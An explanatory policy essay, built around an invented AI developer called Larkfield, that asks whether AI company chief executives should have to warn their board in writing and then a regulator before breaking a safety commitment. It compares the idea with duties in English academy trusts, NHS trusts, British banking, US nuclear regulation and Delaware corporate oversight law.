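# Should AI company chief executives have to warn their board, and then a regulator, before breaking a safety commitment?

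## The decision at issue and who would be warned

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make many of their safety promises in safety frameworks. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Other promises appear in charters, in contracts with investors and donors, or in filings that a law requires. Under a proposed "two-step duty", a chief executive who plans something that conflicts with such a commitment, or with the terms on which the company took someone's money, would have to warn the board in writing. If the board decided to go ahead anyway, the chief executive would then have to notify a regulator. The head of an English academy trust, a charity that runs state-funded schools, already has to take both steps, as CST's *Role of the accounting officer* (2026) explains.

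Larkfield, an invented AI developer, promises in its safety framework that outside testers will finish their work before it releases any new model. For its next model, it gives an independent testing organisation twenty business days, from 1 March to 26 March. On 9 March the chief executive hears that a competitor is about to launch, and decides to release the model on 16 March, ten days before the testing ends. The testers have found nothing alarming, but they have not yet started testing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The head of safety objects, but the board is not due to meet until 30 March.

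Under the two-step duty, the chief executive would have to write to the directors before 16 March, and to the regulator as soon as the directors voted to proceed. The conflict between the plan and the promise triggers the duty, and a vote to proceed after the warning is an override. Without the duty, who must tell whom, and by when, depends on Larkfield's own rules and the legal standing of its promise. The directors might first hear of the early release at their meeting on 30 March, two weeks after customers got the model.

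The details of the Larkfield case are made up, but chief executives do face such commercial pressure. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that his company would delay the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. He called that a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays an Axios report in which several employees of frontier developers worried that executives would put profit before safety when deciding on releases. These fears are about future decisions and don't establish that any chief executive has done what Larkfield's plans to do.

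### Boards, officers and the bodies above them

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's board manages its business or directs the people who do. In practice the directors choose the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and leave the rest to the officers, the senior people who run the company day to day. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 142. Officers* (2023), the company's bylaws or a board resolution set the officers' titles and duties. So Larkfield's directors could pass a resolution making the first step of the two-step duty, warning the board, part of the chief executive's job, without waiting for a legislature. The second step needs somebody outside the company with a reason to receive the notice.

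Larkfield, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute contains no formula for the balance, so two directors could disagree in good faith about whether Larkfield's purpose allows the early release.

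Some developers have a controlling nonprofit or trust above the board, with the power to choose most of the company's directors. At Anthropic this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives the trust no direct means of dismissing the chief executive, so it would have to replace directors and leave the dismissal to them. OpenAI has a nonprofit with its own board. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, describes that board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as overseeing risk management at the company. A duty to warn "the board" of a company like these therefore has to specify which body receives the warning.

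A chief executive can also sit on the board that receives the warning. At Anthropic, Amodei would send his written warning to a board that he sits on and that his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs. The trust elects some of the directors, and the seven co-founders, through a separate company, hold 50.1% of the votes for the others.

Most outside directors have other work. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, its board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Such directors don't read test logs or attend the meetings where release dates change. They depend on what executives put in the board papers and which staff the executives bring to present. At Larkfield, the chief executive knew on 9 March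 that the testing would not finish before the release, but a director would know only after someone chose to tell them.

A regulator is even further removed from the company's work than the board is. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that developers know more about their systems than governments do, and note that regulators have often been caught off guard. Both the board and the regulator would therefore rely on the company for the facts.

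### Who can enforce the promise

Larkfield's sentence about outside testing could appear in four kinds of document. Even if the wording were identical, different people could hold the company to it depending on the document.

The weakest kind of commitment is a policy that the company publishes by choice. If Larkfield breaks it, customers may complain and staff may resign, but usually nobody can fine the company just for that. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary in this sense. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to receive the results, but no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces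 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Parts of the timetable that followed in December are not firm either. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A legislature can give the same sentence legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The European Union has a code of practice that developers may sign as a way of complying with its AI Act. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before a release, and Larkfield took its figure from there.

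A promise can also be written into the company's charter or into an agreement with a public authority. Even with a promise in the charter, very few people can sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. The Delaware Code's *§ 367. Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a)* limits such suits to plaintiffs who together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For an unlisted developer worth $1 trillion, 2% comes to $20 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so $2 million worth is now enough there. Someone harmed by a release who owned no shares could not bring this kind of suit.

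With an agreement, the public authority is itself a party and can act on a breach. Each English academy trust, for example, has a funding agreement with the Secretary of State for Education and must comply with the government's handbook as a condition of that agreement, according to the Department for Education's *Academy trust handbook 2025* (2025). DCAT's *Trust Funding Agreement*, which governs one such trust, makes the Secretary of State's grant conditional on the trust meeting its financial and reporting requirements.

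The last case is a contract with a private funder. Suppose a charitable foundation gave Larkfield $50 million in its early years, on condition that the company kept to its safety framework. Depending on the contract, the foundation could demand that Larkfield keep to the framework or ask for its money back. It could also waive the condition, and outsiders would normally have no say in that. If the contract were confidential, a regulator might not know the condition existed. An English school's funder is also the public authority, but an AI developer may have taken most of its money from people with no public role.

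The same promise can appear in several of these places at once. Larkfield's promise is in its published framework, and the company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, so California could fine it for the early release. But the possibility of a fine after the breach doesn't settle whether the chief executive must tell the directors beforehand.

### Escalation, incident reports, whistleblowing and approval

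The two-step duty is an escalation duty, which requires someone to pass a specified kind of information to a higher authority. People discussing AI regulation often confuse it with three other arrangements, which differ in who provides information, when they provide it, and who can stop the release.

| Arrangement | Who speaks | When | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step duty | The chief executive, who has no choice | Before the company acts | The board |
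| Incident reporting | The company | After harm or a near miss | Nobody, through the report alone |
| Whistleblowing | An employee, who usually has a choice | At any time | Nobody, through the disclosure alone |
| Pre-release approval | The company, as an applicant | Before release | The regulator |

Deadlines for reporting incidents start with an event. In California a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Kodama and Chen give the European deadlines as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. On 16 March Larkfield has nothing to report under any of these rules. It has released a model with some of the tests undone,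 and perhaps no harm will ever follow. Kolt and colleagues would have developers also report near misses and the results of safety evaluations. A government would then learn much more about Larkfield's model, but Larkfield could report test results without disclosing that its chief executive means to release the model before the tests are complete.

Whistleblowing would fall to someone like Larkfield's head of safety. California protects employees with responsibility for risk when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers there must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns inside the company. Anthropic describes such a channel among its *voluntary commitments*, and staff can use it to report possible breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling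 Policy. These arrangements make it safer for the head of safety to speak, but the head of safety must still decide whether to do so. The two-step duty would require the chief executive who planned the breach to give the warning.

Under pre-release approval, Larkfield would need a regulator's consent before releasing a model, as a drug company does before selling a new medicine. The United States has moved towards government review of AI models without going that far. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In his essay of 30 November,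 Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily, so such a federal power was still a proposal at the start of December.

The two-step duty would not create such a power. Suppose that Larkfield's directors receive the warning on 11 March, meet by video the next day and vote to release. The chief executive writes to the regulator that afternoon. The duty does not prevent the release on 16 March. Whether the regulator can act in the remaining four days depends on other laws.

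### Four positions and three questions

There are four broad answers to whether chief executives should carry this duty.

- Lawmakers or funders should adopt it, with both steps, and place it on the chief executive.
- Company law and the developers' own rules already give boards what they need, so a new duty would add little.
- Laws that make the whole company report, and that protect employees who speak up, are a better instrument than a duty on one person.
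- Somebody inside the company should have to give the warning, but that person should not be the chief executive.

The disagreement is partly about whether a chief executive who wants to release on 16 March would really write to the directors to say that the plan breaks a promise. It is also about which commitments are definite enough to trigger a warning. Larkfield's promise has an end date that anyone can check, while a charter purpose such as responsible development has none. The remaining question is what a board needs to act on a warning. Larkfield's directors would have a few days and a letter from the person whose plan they are judging, but no results from the cyberattack tests, which nobody has run yet.

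## The case for a duty to warn the board and then the regulator

English academy trusts already follow the fullest working model of the two-step duty. Each trust's board must appoint, in writing, an accounting officer, the senior executive who is personally responsible for the proper use of public money. This should be the principal in a trust with one school and the chief executive in a trust with several. The officer answers to Parliament and to the accounting officer of the Department for Education, which funds the trust. A similar duty at an AI developer would also fall on one named person, who could not delegate it.

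### The rule for academy trusts

Paragraphs 1.36 to 1.38 of the Department for Education's 2025 handbook set out the duty. It starts well before any dispute, because the officer must take personal responsibility for assuring the board that the trust is complying with the handbook and its funding agreement, and may not delegate that responsibility. CST, the membership body for school trusts, accepts that officers rely on their chief financial officers for day-to-day financial management. But an officer who passed on a colleague's mistaken figures would still have to answer for them.

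The accounting officer must warn the board in writing if it considers a plan that conflicts with the handbook, the funding agreement or the trust's articles, which are its constitution. For example, since 1 October 2026 a trust has needed the department's approval before advertising a new post that pays more than £174,000. If the trustees wanted to advertise for a director of education on £190,000 without that approval, the officer would have to advise them in writing that the plan was incompatible with the handbook.

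The officer must also warn the trustees in writing when a plan conflicts with the officer's own duties to ensure regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. Regularity means, roughly, that the trust has legal authority for the spending, and feasibility means that it can carry out the plan accurately and on schedule. These warnings depend more on judgement, and could concern a plan that wastes money but breaks no specific rule.

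The duty also covers failures to act. For example, a trust must have a chief financial officer, so if the board left the post empty to save a salary, the accounting officer would have to write to the board.

Trustees can argue against the warning. The officer has to consider their reasons and may decide that the objection was mistaken, perhaps because the £190,000 job turns out not to be a new post. If the trustees still mean to go ahead and the officer still thinks the plan is a breach, the handbook requires the officer to notify the department's accounting officer immediately, in writing.

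The officer never has a veto. The trustees can place their advertisement, and the department then decides how to respond. It can issue a notice to improve, a formal intervention, and recover money where it finds irregularity or fraud. According to Azets' *academy trust handbook 2026 summary of key changes* (2026), the Secretary of State may also impose corrective actions and a timetable on a trust that breaches its funding agreement, and a court order could follow.

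The duty appears to be the same in the 2026 edition, which took effect on 1 October. It is not among the main changes listed in the Department for Education's *Letter to accounting officers* (2026), or in the longer list in *Academy Trust Handbook 2026* (2026), a guide by the accountancy firm UHY. Mondaq's *Academy Trust Handbook 2026* (2026) finds no material change to the regulatory framework as a whole. CST's guidance of July 2026, which already covers the October changes to executive pay, restates the requirements for written advice, consideration of the board's reasons and notice to the department. The duty is probably now in paragraphs 1.41 to 1.43, because the new edition adds five paragraphs on inclusion earlier in the same part.

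The 2026 edition does add a related duty, at paragraph 2.21. When a trust's ability to continue as a going concern is at risk, meaning it may be unable to pay its way, the accounting officer must tell the board. The trustees must then act, which includes notifying the department. UHY suggests that the department wanted to hear about financial trouble before it surfaced in the annual accounts or the audit. Having the board, rather than the accounting officer, contact the government makes sense when the board wants help with its finances. It would work less well at Larkfield, where the directors would be reporting a breach they had just voted for.

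### Versions for colleges and hospitals

Further education colleges, which mainly teach people over 16, have nearly the same rule. In *Part 1* of the colleges' handbook, the government adds that the officer's duty does not reduce the governors' own responsibility for overseeing compliance, so governors can't defend themselves by saying that someone else had to warn them. CCN's *Finance Regs Appendix E CFH Compliance Checklist v1.0*, a college compliance document, reproduces an older wording under which the board gave its reasons for proceeding in writing, so that the file contained both sides of the disagreement.

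Until 31 July 2019, privately run colleges had a version of this duty that brought the government in sooner. For their students to qualify for public loans, these colleges had to nominate an accountable officer, normally the chief executive or an equivalent director, who signed a declaration. The Office for Students' *Regulatory advice 10* (2018) lists the responsibilities it contained. The officer had to tell the department if any action or policy being considered appeared incompatible with the conditions attached to the college's status. If the college then decided to proceed, the officer had to tell the department again, immediately and in writing.

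The declaration differed from the academy rule in timing and in two other ways. An apparent conflict was enough, even if the officer was not sure that the plan was a breach, and the officer did not have to advise the governing body first. A department working under these terms would hear about more plans, including some that the college later dropped.

The same document has a much weaker arrangement for publicly funded universities. Their accountable officers had to report material changes to the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, but the officer judged whether a change was material "in agreement with the governing body". A governing body that disagreed could apparently have prevented the report. The deadline was firmer for publicly funded further education colleges, whose officers had to report planned mergers and other major changes at least three months before they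 took effect.

In an extreme case, the regulator could also ask a university's governing body to replace an unreliable vice-chancellor as accountable officer, while leaving it free to keep them as vice-chancellor. An AI regulator might find a similar power useful, because directors would probably resist an order to dismiss a founder much more than an order to give the founder's reporting duty to a colleague.

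Hospitals run by NHS foundation trusts follow yet another procedure. According to the government page *NHS foundation trusts*, the NHS Act 2006 makes the chief executive the accounting officer, and the relevant memorandum is statutory guidance. The text dates from 2015 and still names Monitor, a regulator whose functions passed to NHS England in 2022.

Under Monitor's *NHS foundation trust accounting officer memorandum* (2015), a chief executive who thinks a proposed transaction would be improper or irregular should put the objection and the reasons in writing. If the board decides to proceed, the chief executive should ask for a written instruction, much as a senior British civil servant may ask a minister for one. The chief executive should also inform the regulator before the board decides, if possible, and in any event before anyone carries out the decision. The stated purpose of this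 timing is to let the regulator intervene.

If the board overrules the chief executive, he or she must comply. The objection and the instruction go to the regulator and to the trust's external auditors, who have a separate duty under *Audit of accounts of NHS foundation trusts* to refer planned unlawful spending to NHS England. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, can be expected to accept that a chief executive who has followed the procedure bears no personal responsibility for the transaction.

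Monitor also made an exception for emergencies. If extreme urgency leaves no time for written advice before the decision, the chief executive must make sure that the advice and the instruction are both written down immediately afterwards. That exception is sensible in a hospital, but an AI developer could try to use it for every release, since a competitor's launch will always seem urgent to the people who have to respond to it.

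### Personal duties in banking and nuclear power

All of these rules are attached to public money or public institutions. An AI developer is a private company that spends mostly its investors' money, so its chief executive might fairly ask why Parliament's rules for schools are relevant. Banking and nuclear power are closer precedents, because in both industries governments have put reporting duties on individual executives of private firms.

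Britain's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. It grew out of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. One of its conduct rules requires senior managers to disclose appropriately any information that the financial regulators would reasonably expect to receive, even if nobody has asked for it.

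That trigger is broad and has no fixed deadline. The manager has to work out what the regulator would want to know, but does not have to warn the board first or wait for a vote. A bank's chief executive who planned to break a published promise about customers' safety would find it hard to argue that the regulator would not want to know.

The evidence that the regime works is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of its two regulators, evaluated the regime in December 2020, a large majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But those firms were describing their own industry to their supervisor. They were also judging the whole regime, which includes vetting managers and assigning each one defined responsibilities, so their answers can't show how much the disclosure rule contributed.

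American nuclear law is far more exact. A federal regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, applies to companies that build, run or supply nuclear facilities. As of 2025, a company that discovers a departure from technical requirements normally has 60 days to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, the company must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation. That person must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within two days of receiving the information and follow up in writing within 30 days. The same process applies to failures to comply with nuclear safety law. A director or responsible officer who knowingly and consciously fails to give the notice faces a civil penalty.

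So a legislature can put a personal duty on a private company's executives, give them two days to comply and fine them if they deliberately stay silent. Part 21 is less useful for deciding what should trigger the duty at an AI developer, because its two-day period starts with evidence of a defect or a breach. Nobody at Larkfield has found a defect, because nobody has yet run the cyberattack tests.

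Neither the banking regime nor the nuclear one has the academy rule's sequence of a warning, a board decision and a notice to the regulator, and neither do the AI measures described earlier. California's SB 53 and New York's reporting law put their duties on the developer as a company, and the signatories to the European code of practice are also companies. A two-step duty for an AI chief executive would have to combine the academy rule's sequence with the personal liability used in banking or nuclear power.

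### What a warning adds without a veto

The value of the academy rule depends on what would have happened without it. The rule can look like a formality because the board is still free to do what it originally wanted.

Companies can break promises without anybody clearly deciding to. At Larkfield, the chief executive might mention the competitor to one director by phone, the marketing team might announce a date, and the head of safety's objection might stay in a message thread. A month later, everyone could sincerely disagree about who had agreed to shorten the testing. If the chief executive has to tell the board in a letter that releasing on 16 March breaks the company's promise, the directors have to vote for or against breaking it. The letter and the minutes record who knew about the conflict and who approved it.

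Directors can also no longer say that nobody told them, an excuse the banking commission complained about. An outside director who saw only a launch date in the board papers could say afterwards that the release looked routine, but one who had received a letter headed "conflict with our safety framework" could not. The letter also protects honest directors, because one who votes against the release can later prove what the objection was and when the board heard it.

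The regulator, meanwhile, hears about the plan before the company acts on it. Even without the power to stop a release, officials could ask Larkfield for the results so far, ask the outside testers what they had left to test, or alert the agencies that defend computer networks. An incident report could prompt the same steps, but by then the model might already have helped somebody break into a hospital's systems.

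The duty is also a light burden. A licensing system creates work for a company at every release, even when nothing is wrong with it, while a chief executive whose company keeps its safety commitments would never have to write a warning letter. A company that often has to write them may need to change its commitments or its habits, and the letters would be a reasonable way to notice this.

Having to write the warning might even lead the chief executive to drop the plan. "We promised to finish these tests and I propose that we don't" is an uncomfortable sentence to write, and a chief executive drafting it might first ask the testers whether they could do the cyberattack work sooner. This argument rests on reasoning about people rather than on data. The school, college and hospital documents set out what officers must do, but they contain no figures on how often a warning has changed a board's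 mind.

The academy system makes silence riskier by requiring the accounting officer to sign a yearly statement on regularity, propriety and compliance. The statement goes to the department with the audited accounts, and CST notes that the external auditors must review it. An officer who kept quiet about a breach in March would have to mention it in the annual statement or sign something misleading. A yearly statement from Larkfield's chief executive that the company had kept its safety commitments, or had reported each exception, would have the same effect, and would make it harder to claim a year later that everyone had forgotten the early release.

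The academy rule is binding because of a funding agreement, which suggests that a similar duty for AI companies wouldn't need new legislation. A government that gave a developer a grant, computing power or a large contract could make the two-step duty a condition and name the official who should receive the notice. The condition would apply only to developers that wanted what the government was offering. But a public funder, unlike a private foundation, could answer to a legislature for how it handled the warning.

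### Larkfield's release, day by day

The duty to warn applies from Tuesday 9 March, when Larkfield's chief executive decides on the early release knowing that it conflicts with the safety framework.

On Wednesday 10 March the chief executive asks the testers what they have finished and what they haven't. On Thursday 11 March the chief executive sends the warning to every director. A useful letter would quote the promise, give the planned release date and state that the testers have not begun testing for cyberattacks. It would explain what Larkfield stands to lose by waiting until testing ends on 26 March. It would also set out alternatives, such as testing the model's cyberattack abilities first, or releasing it to a few customers on 16 March and to everyone else later.

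The directors meet by video on Friday 12 March, accept the commercial argument and vote to release on 16 March. That Friday afternoon, the chief executive writes to the regulator, enclosing the warning and the board's reasons. If the directors had refused or asked for one of the alternatives, the regulator might never have needed to hear about it.

The regulator has four days between the notice and the release, but two are a weekend and only Monday 15 March is a full working day. If the official who handles notices is on leave, or nobody at the agency can judge a model's hacking ability in time, the model will probably come out before anyone has formed a view. Immediate notice is not much use if the board votes just before the release.

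The other rules would have brought the regulator in at different times.

| Rule applied to Larkfield | When the regulator would hear | What else would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Academy trusts | Friday 12 March, after the vote | The chief executive would first consider the board's reasons |
| Privately run colleges, until 2019 | Around Tuesday 9 March, and again on 12 March | The regulator could hear before the directors did |
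| NHS foundation trusts | Before the vote if possible, and before 16 March at the latest | The chief executive would ask for a written instruction and then carry it out |
| Senior Managers Regime | No fixed date | The chief executive would judge what the regulator expected to know |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | Within two days of a director or responsible officer receiving evidence of a defect or breach | Unfinished tests alone might not count |

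The college rule would give officials a week, including four full working days, but they would also read about plans that boards later rejected, and companies would have to trust them with commercially sensitive release dates. It would be simpler to keep the academy sequence and make Larkfield wait, say, five working days after the regulator received the notice before releasing the model. If the directors voted on 12 March, the earliest release date would be Friday 19 March, three days later than the chief executive wanted. The regulator would still have no veto, but the duty to warn would become a short compulsory delay, which developers would certainly oppose.

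### The executive who proposes the breach

The rule for school academy trusts is written for a board that wants to do something and an executive who objects. Larkfield differs in an important way, because at an AI developer the executive will usually have the plan, and the directors may not know about it.

The wording is also a problem, because the accounting officer must give written advice about action that the board is considering, and on 9 March Larkfield's board isn't considering anything. A chief executive who wanted to avoid writing the letter could keep the release off the agenda by arguing that launch dates are a matter for management. The general duty to assure the board about compliance might still apply, but it would be safer for the duty to warn to cover any action the company plans, whoever proposed it.

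The officer's chance to reconsider also works differently. In a school it filters out mistaken objections, since an officer who finds the trustees' reasons convincing doesn't have to notify the department. Larkfield's chief executive gave the directors their reasons and will naturally find them convincing. If the notice depended on the chief executive still believing the release was a breach, the regulator might never receive it, so the board's vote to proceed would have to be enough to require the notice.

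Giving AI company chief executives the protection that hospital chief executives receive would be worse still. That protection makes sense for somebody who advised against a transaction and then had to carry it out, but Larkfield's chief executive wants the written instruction. With the same protection, the chief executive could send a brief warning, win the vote and end up less answerable for the early release than if the board had never been involved. Any such protection should go only to an executive who actually advised the board against the plan.

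In English schools, the government does not always leave a decision to the accounting officer and the board when the executive has something to gain. CST names executive pay, procurement and deals with connected people as areas where accounting officers must take particular care over conflicts of interest, and the trust needs the department's advance approval for some of these. According to UHY, the 2026 edition allows executive pay to rise faster than teachers' pay only if there is a clear justification and the department has agreed beforehand. Someone who took the schools as a model could conclude that a chief executive should also need approval before breaking a safety promise, and that a letter is too weak.

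But the new going-concern duty suggests the opposite. The head of a trust that is running out of money has an obvious motive to keep quiet about it, at least until the next funding round. The department still made that person responsible for telling the board, presumably because nobody else would know as early. The same was true of Larkfield's chief executive on 9 March.

Finally, an academy trust's board can't rewrite the handbook, but Larkfield's directors wrote, or at least approved, their own safety framework and can change it. On 12 March they could vote to cut the testing period to ten business days, and the company could then release the model on 16 March without breaking any commitment still in force. To cover this case, the duty would have to apply to the amendment as well, at least when the company changes a commitment in order to do something that the old wording ruled out.

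## The case for relying on company law and the developers' own rules

Delaware law probably already requires Larkfield's chief executive to tell the directors about the plan to release the model on 16 March. If so, a new duty to warn them might add little except paperwork. This is the main argument for relying on company law and the developers' own rules, which have included the White House accord since September 2026.

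### What executives already owe their directors

A company's officers are its agents, and an agent has to keep the principal informed. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster explains how this duty applies to executives in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). He relies on the *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow. Under the *Restatement*, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to have, or that are material to the agent's duties. The duty also covers facts that the agent should have known, so an agent can't avoid it by not looking.

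Larkfield's directors would surely want to know that the company was about to break a published promise. An earlier Delaware ruling, *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), required officers to disclose material information to a superior officer or the board. A chief executive has no superior officer, so the disclosure has to go to the board. Telling the directors on 30 March is of little use if customers already have the model.

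This duty is looser than the one on the head of an academy trust. Larkfield's chief executive wouldn't have to write anything down, state that the plan breaks a promise, or meet a fixed deadline. The duty also depends on what the principal wants. If the directors had once told the chief executive not to bother them with launch dates, the chief executive could reasonably claim to be following instructions by saying nothing. But Larkfield's board could also require more, such as a written warning five days before any departure from the safety framework.

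### From Caremark to McDonald's

Delaware's judges have also developed a duty of oversight, at first only for directors. Caremark International, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million after federal prosecutors charged it over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. When the Court of Chancery approved a settlement in 1996, it explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them whether the company is complying with the law.

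Courts now allow two kinds of claim under *Caremark*, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. Stockholders can allege that the directors never set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's suit continue against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The suit could continue because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* concludes from the case that a company with "mission-critical" risks needs a system for bringing them to its directors.

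The *Boeing* ruling of 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The Court of Chancery let stockholders pursue the directors on both kinds of claim. The stockholders alleged that the board had no adequate reporting on aircraft safety when the company brought the plane into service, and that the directors later ignored signs that it was dangerous.

*McDonald's* extended the duty to officers. Stockholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had let a culture of sexual harassment develop, had harassed employees himself and, as the law firm O'Melveny recounts, had not properly reported the problems to his superiors. Employees had filed coordinated complaints with a federal agency and walked out in 30 cities. In January 2023 Laster refused to dismiss the claims, holding that officers must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting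 systems in their own areas and must deal with red flags or report them upward.

Part of Laster's reasoning was that boards meet perhaps six to ten times a year, while officers are at work all the time and are far more likely to notice trouble. He also imagined an officer telling the directors that gathering information and reporting it to them was not part of the job, and wrote that such an officer "would not hold that position for long".

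The duty is wider for a chief executive than for most officers. A head of sales may have to report only problems in sales, unless a warning sign elsewhere is very prominent or suggests that the company is breaking the law. The Delaware Court of Chancery expected a chief executive's oversight duty to cover the whole company. Larkfield's chief executive therefore couldn't say that unfinished cyberattack tests were the head of safety's responsibility.

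The ruling is also relevant to an executive who proposes the breach. Fairhurst allegedly committed some of the misconduct he should have reported. Laster did not excuse his silence for that reason, and counted the alleged harassment among the facts that suggested bad faith. A court would probably reject an argument by Larkfield's chief executive that officers need only report other people's wrongdoing.

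### Where a lawsuit would fail

Anyone who sued Larkfield's chief executive for a failure of oversight would have to prove bad faith, with evidence that the chief executive had consciously ignored a red flag. Showing that a sensible executive would have told the board would not be enough.

An earlier case against the insurer AIG is an example. The court inferred that two senior officers, who also sat on the board, knew of large financial frauds and hid them from the independent directors. By contrast, Larkfield's chief executive could say that the testers had found nothing alarming, that ten days seemed a minor change, and that release dates had always been up to management. A judge might think this careless but still not find bad faith.

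A plaintiff could rely on the agent's duty to inform instead, and *Hampshire* suggests that gross negligence would then be enough for liability. But Delaware courts define gross negligence as something close to recklessness, a harder standard to meet than criminal negligence. Since August 2022, companies have also been able to use their charters to protect officers from stockholders' claims of mere carelessness. Vedder Price's *A New Red Flag for Corporate Executives* points out that such a clause can't cover bad faith, so stockholders may try to present carelessness as a failure of oversight.

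A plaintiff can more easily allege bad faith when the red flags concern a mission-critical risk, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Dismisses Director Oversight Claims Related to Mission Critical Risk*. Stanford Law School says that the safety and controllability of self-improving AI could plausibly be such a risk for a company whose core product depends on it, but that no court has yet decided this.

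The case closest to Larkfield's facts involves an airline. Tower Air's director of safety told its officers about maintenance problems, and they allegedly did nothing. In 2005 a federal appeals court let a claim against the officers proceed, because lives were at stake. The court was less sure whether failing to report the problems to the directors was a separate wrong, and it left that question open.

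#### A broken law and a broken promise

Delaware's oversight cases mostly concern companies that broke the law. In 2020 hackers attacked SolarWinds' customers through its software updates. Stockholders sued the directors, and the courts dismissed the case. According to Stanford Law School, this and other rulings mean that directors aren't liable for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk unless they ignored red flags in bad faith or the company broke the law.

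The law is less clear on risks that only voluntary standards cover. In the SolarWinds case, the court could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which such a risk was critical enough to matter. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics thinks that some uses of AI could plausibly qualify, given how severe the harm might be. A future plaintiff could argue this, but it is not a settled rule.

California's SB 53 has made the distinction between breaking a safety commitment and breaking the law less important for large developers, since the state can fine a company such as Larkfield for failing to follow its own framework. An executive who plans to depart from that framework may therefore be planning to break the law, which Delaware courts treat much more seriously than breaking a voluntary commitment. But what counts as a violation remains unclear, and no statute yet enforces other commitments,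 such as a promise in a speech or a signature on the White House accord.

#### Who could sue, and for what

The right to sue an officer for harming the company belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must show either that the board wrongly refused to sue or that asking it to would have been futile, for example because the directors were too compromised to judge fairly.

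This rule ended the McDonald's case. On 1 March 2023, five weeks after the ruling on officers, the court found that the stockholders had not shown bad faith by the directors (Paul, Weiss, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*). The same day, it dismissed the oversight claims against Fairhurst (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, *What The 3rd McD's Ruling Means For Claims Against Officers*, 2023) because the stockholders had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023).

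If Larkfield's chief executive did not inform the directors, they would have done nothing wrong themselves, so a court would probably trust them to decide whether the company should sue. They might decide against it to protect the company's reputation. If the company went bankrupt, a trustee could bring the claim without asking them, but far too late to affect the release.

Larkfield's status as a public benefit corporation changes this only a little. Its directors must balance different interests, which gives them a stronger reason to want safety information. Section 365 of the Delaware Code protects a director's decision about that balance if it is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not wholly unreasonable, so directors who want this protection should insist that executives keep them informed. The status also makes it easier for directors to refuse an early release that would have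 made money, but it doesn't give people outside the company a right to safety information.

Damages also require a loss. If Larkfield releases the model on 16 March and nothing goes wrong, the company may have profited from the broken promise, and there is no loss to compensate. If the model helps someone attack a hospital, the lawsuit could take years. Blue Bell's outbreak was in 2015, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court decided only that the case could continue.

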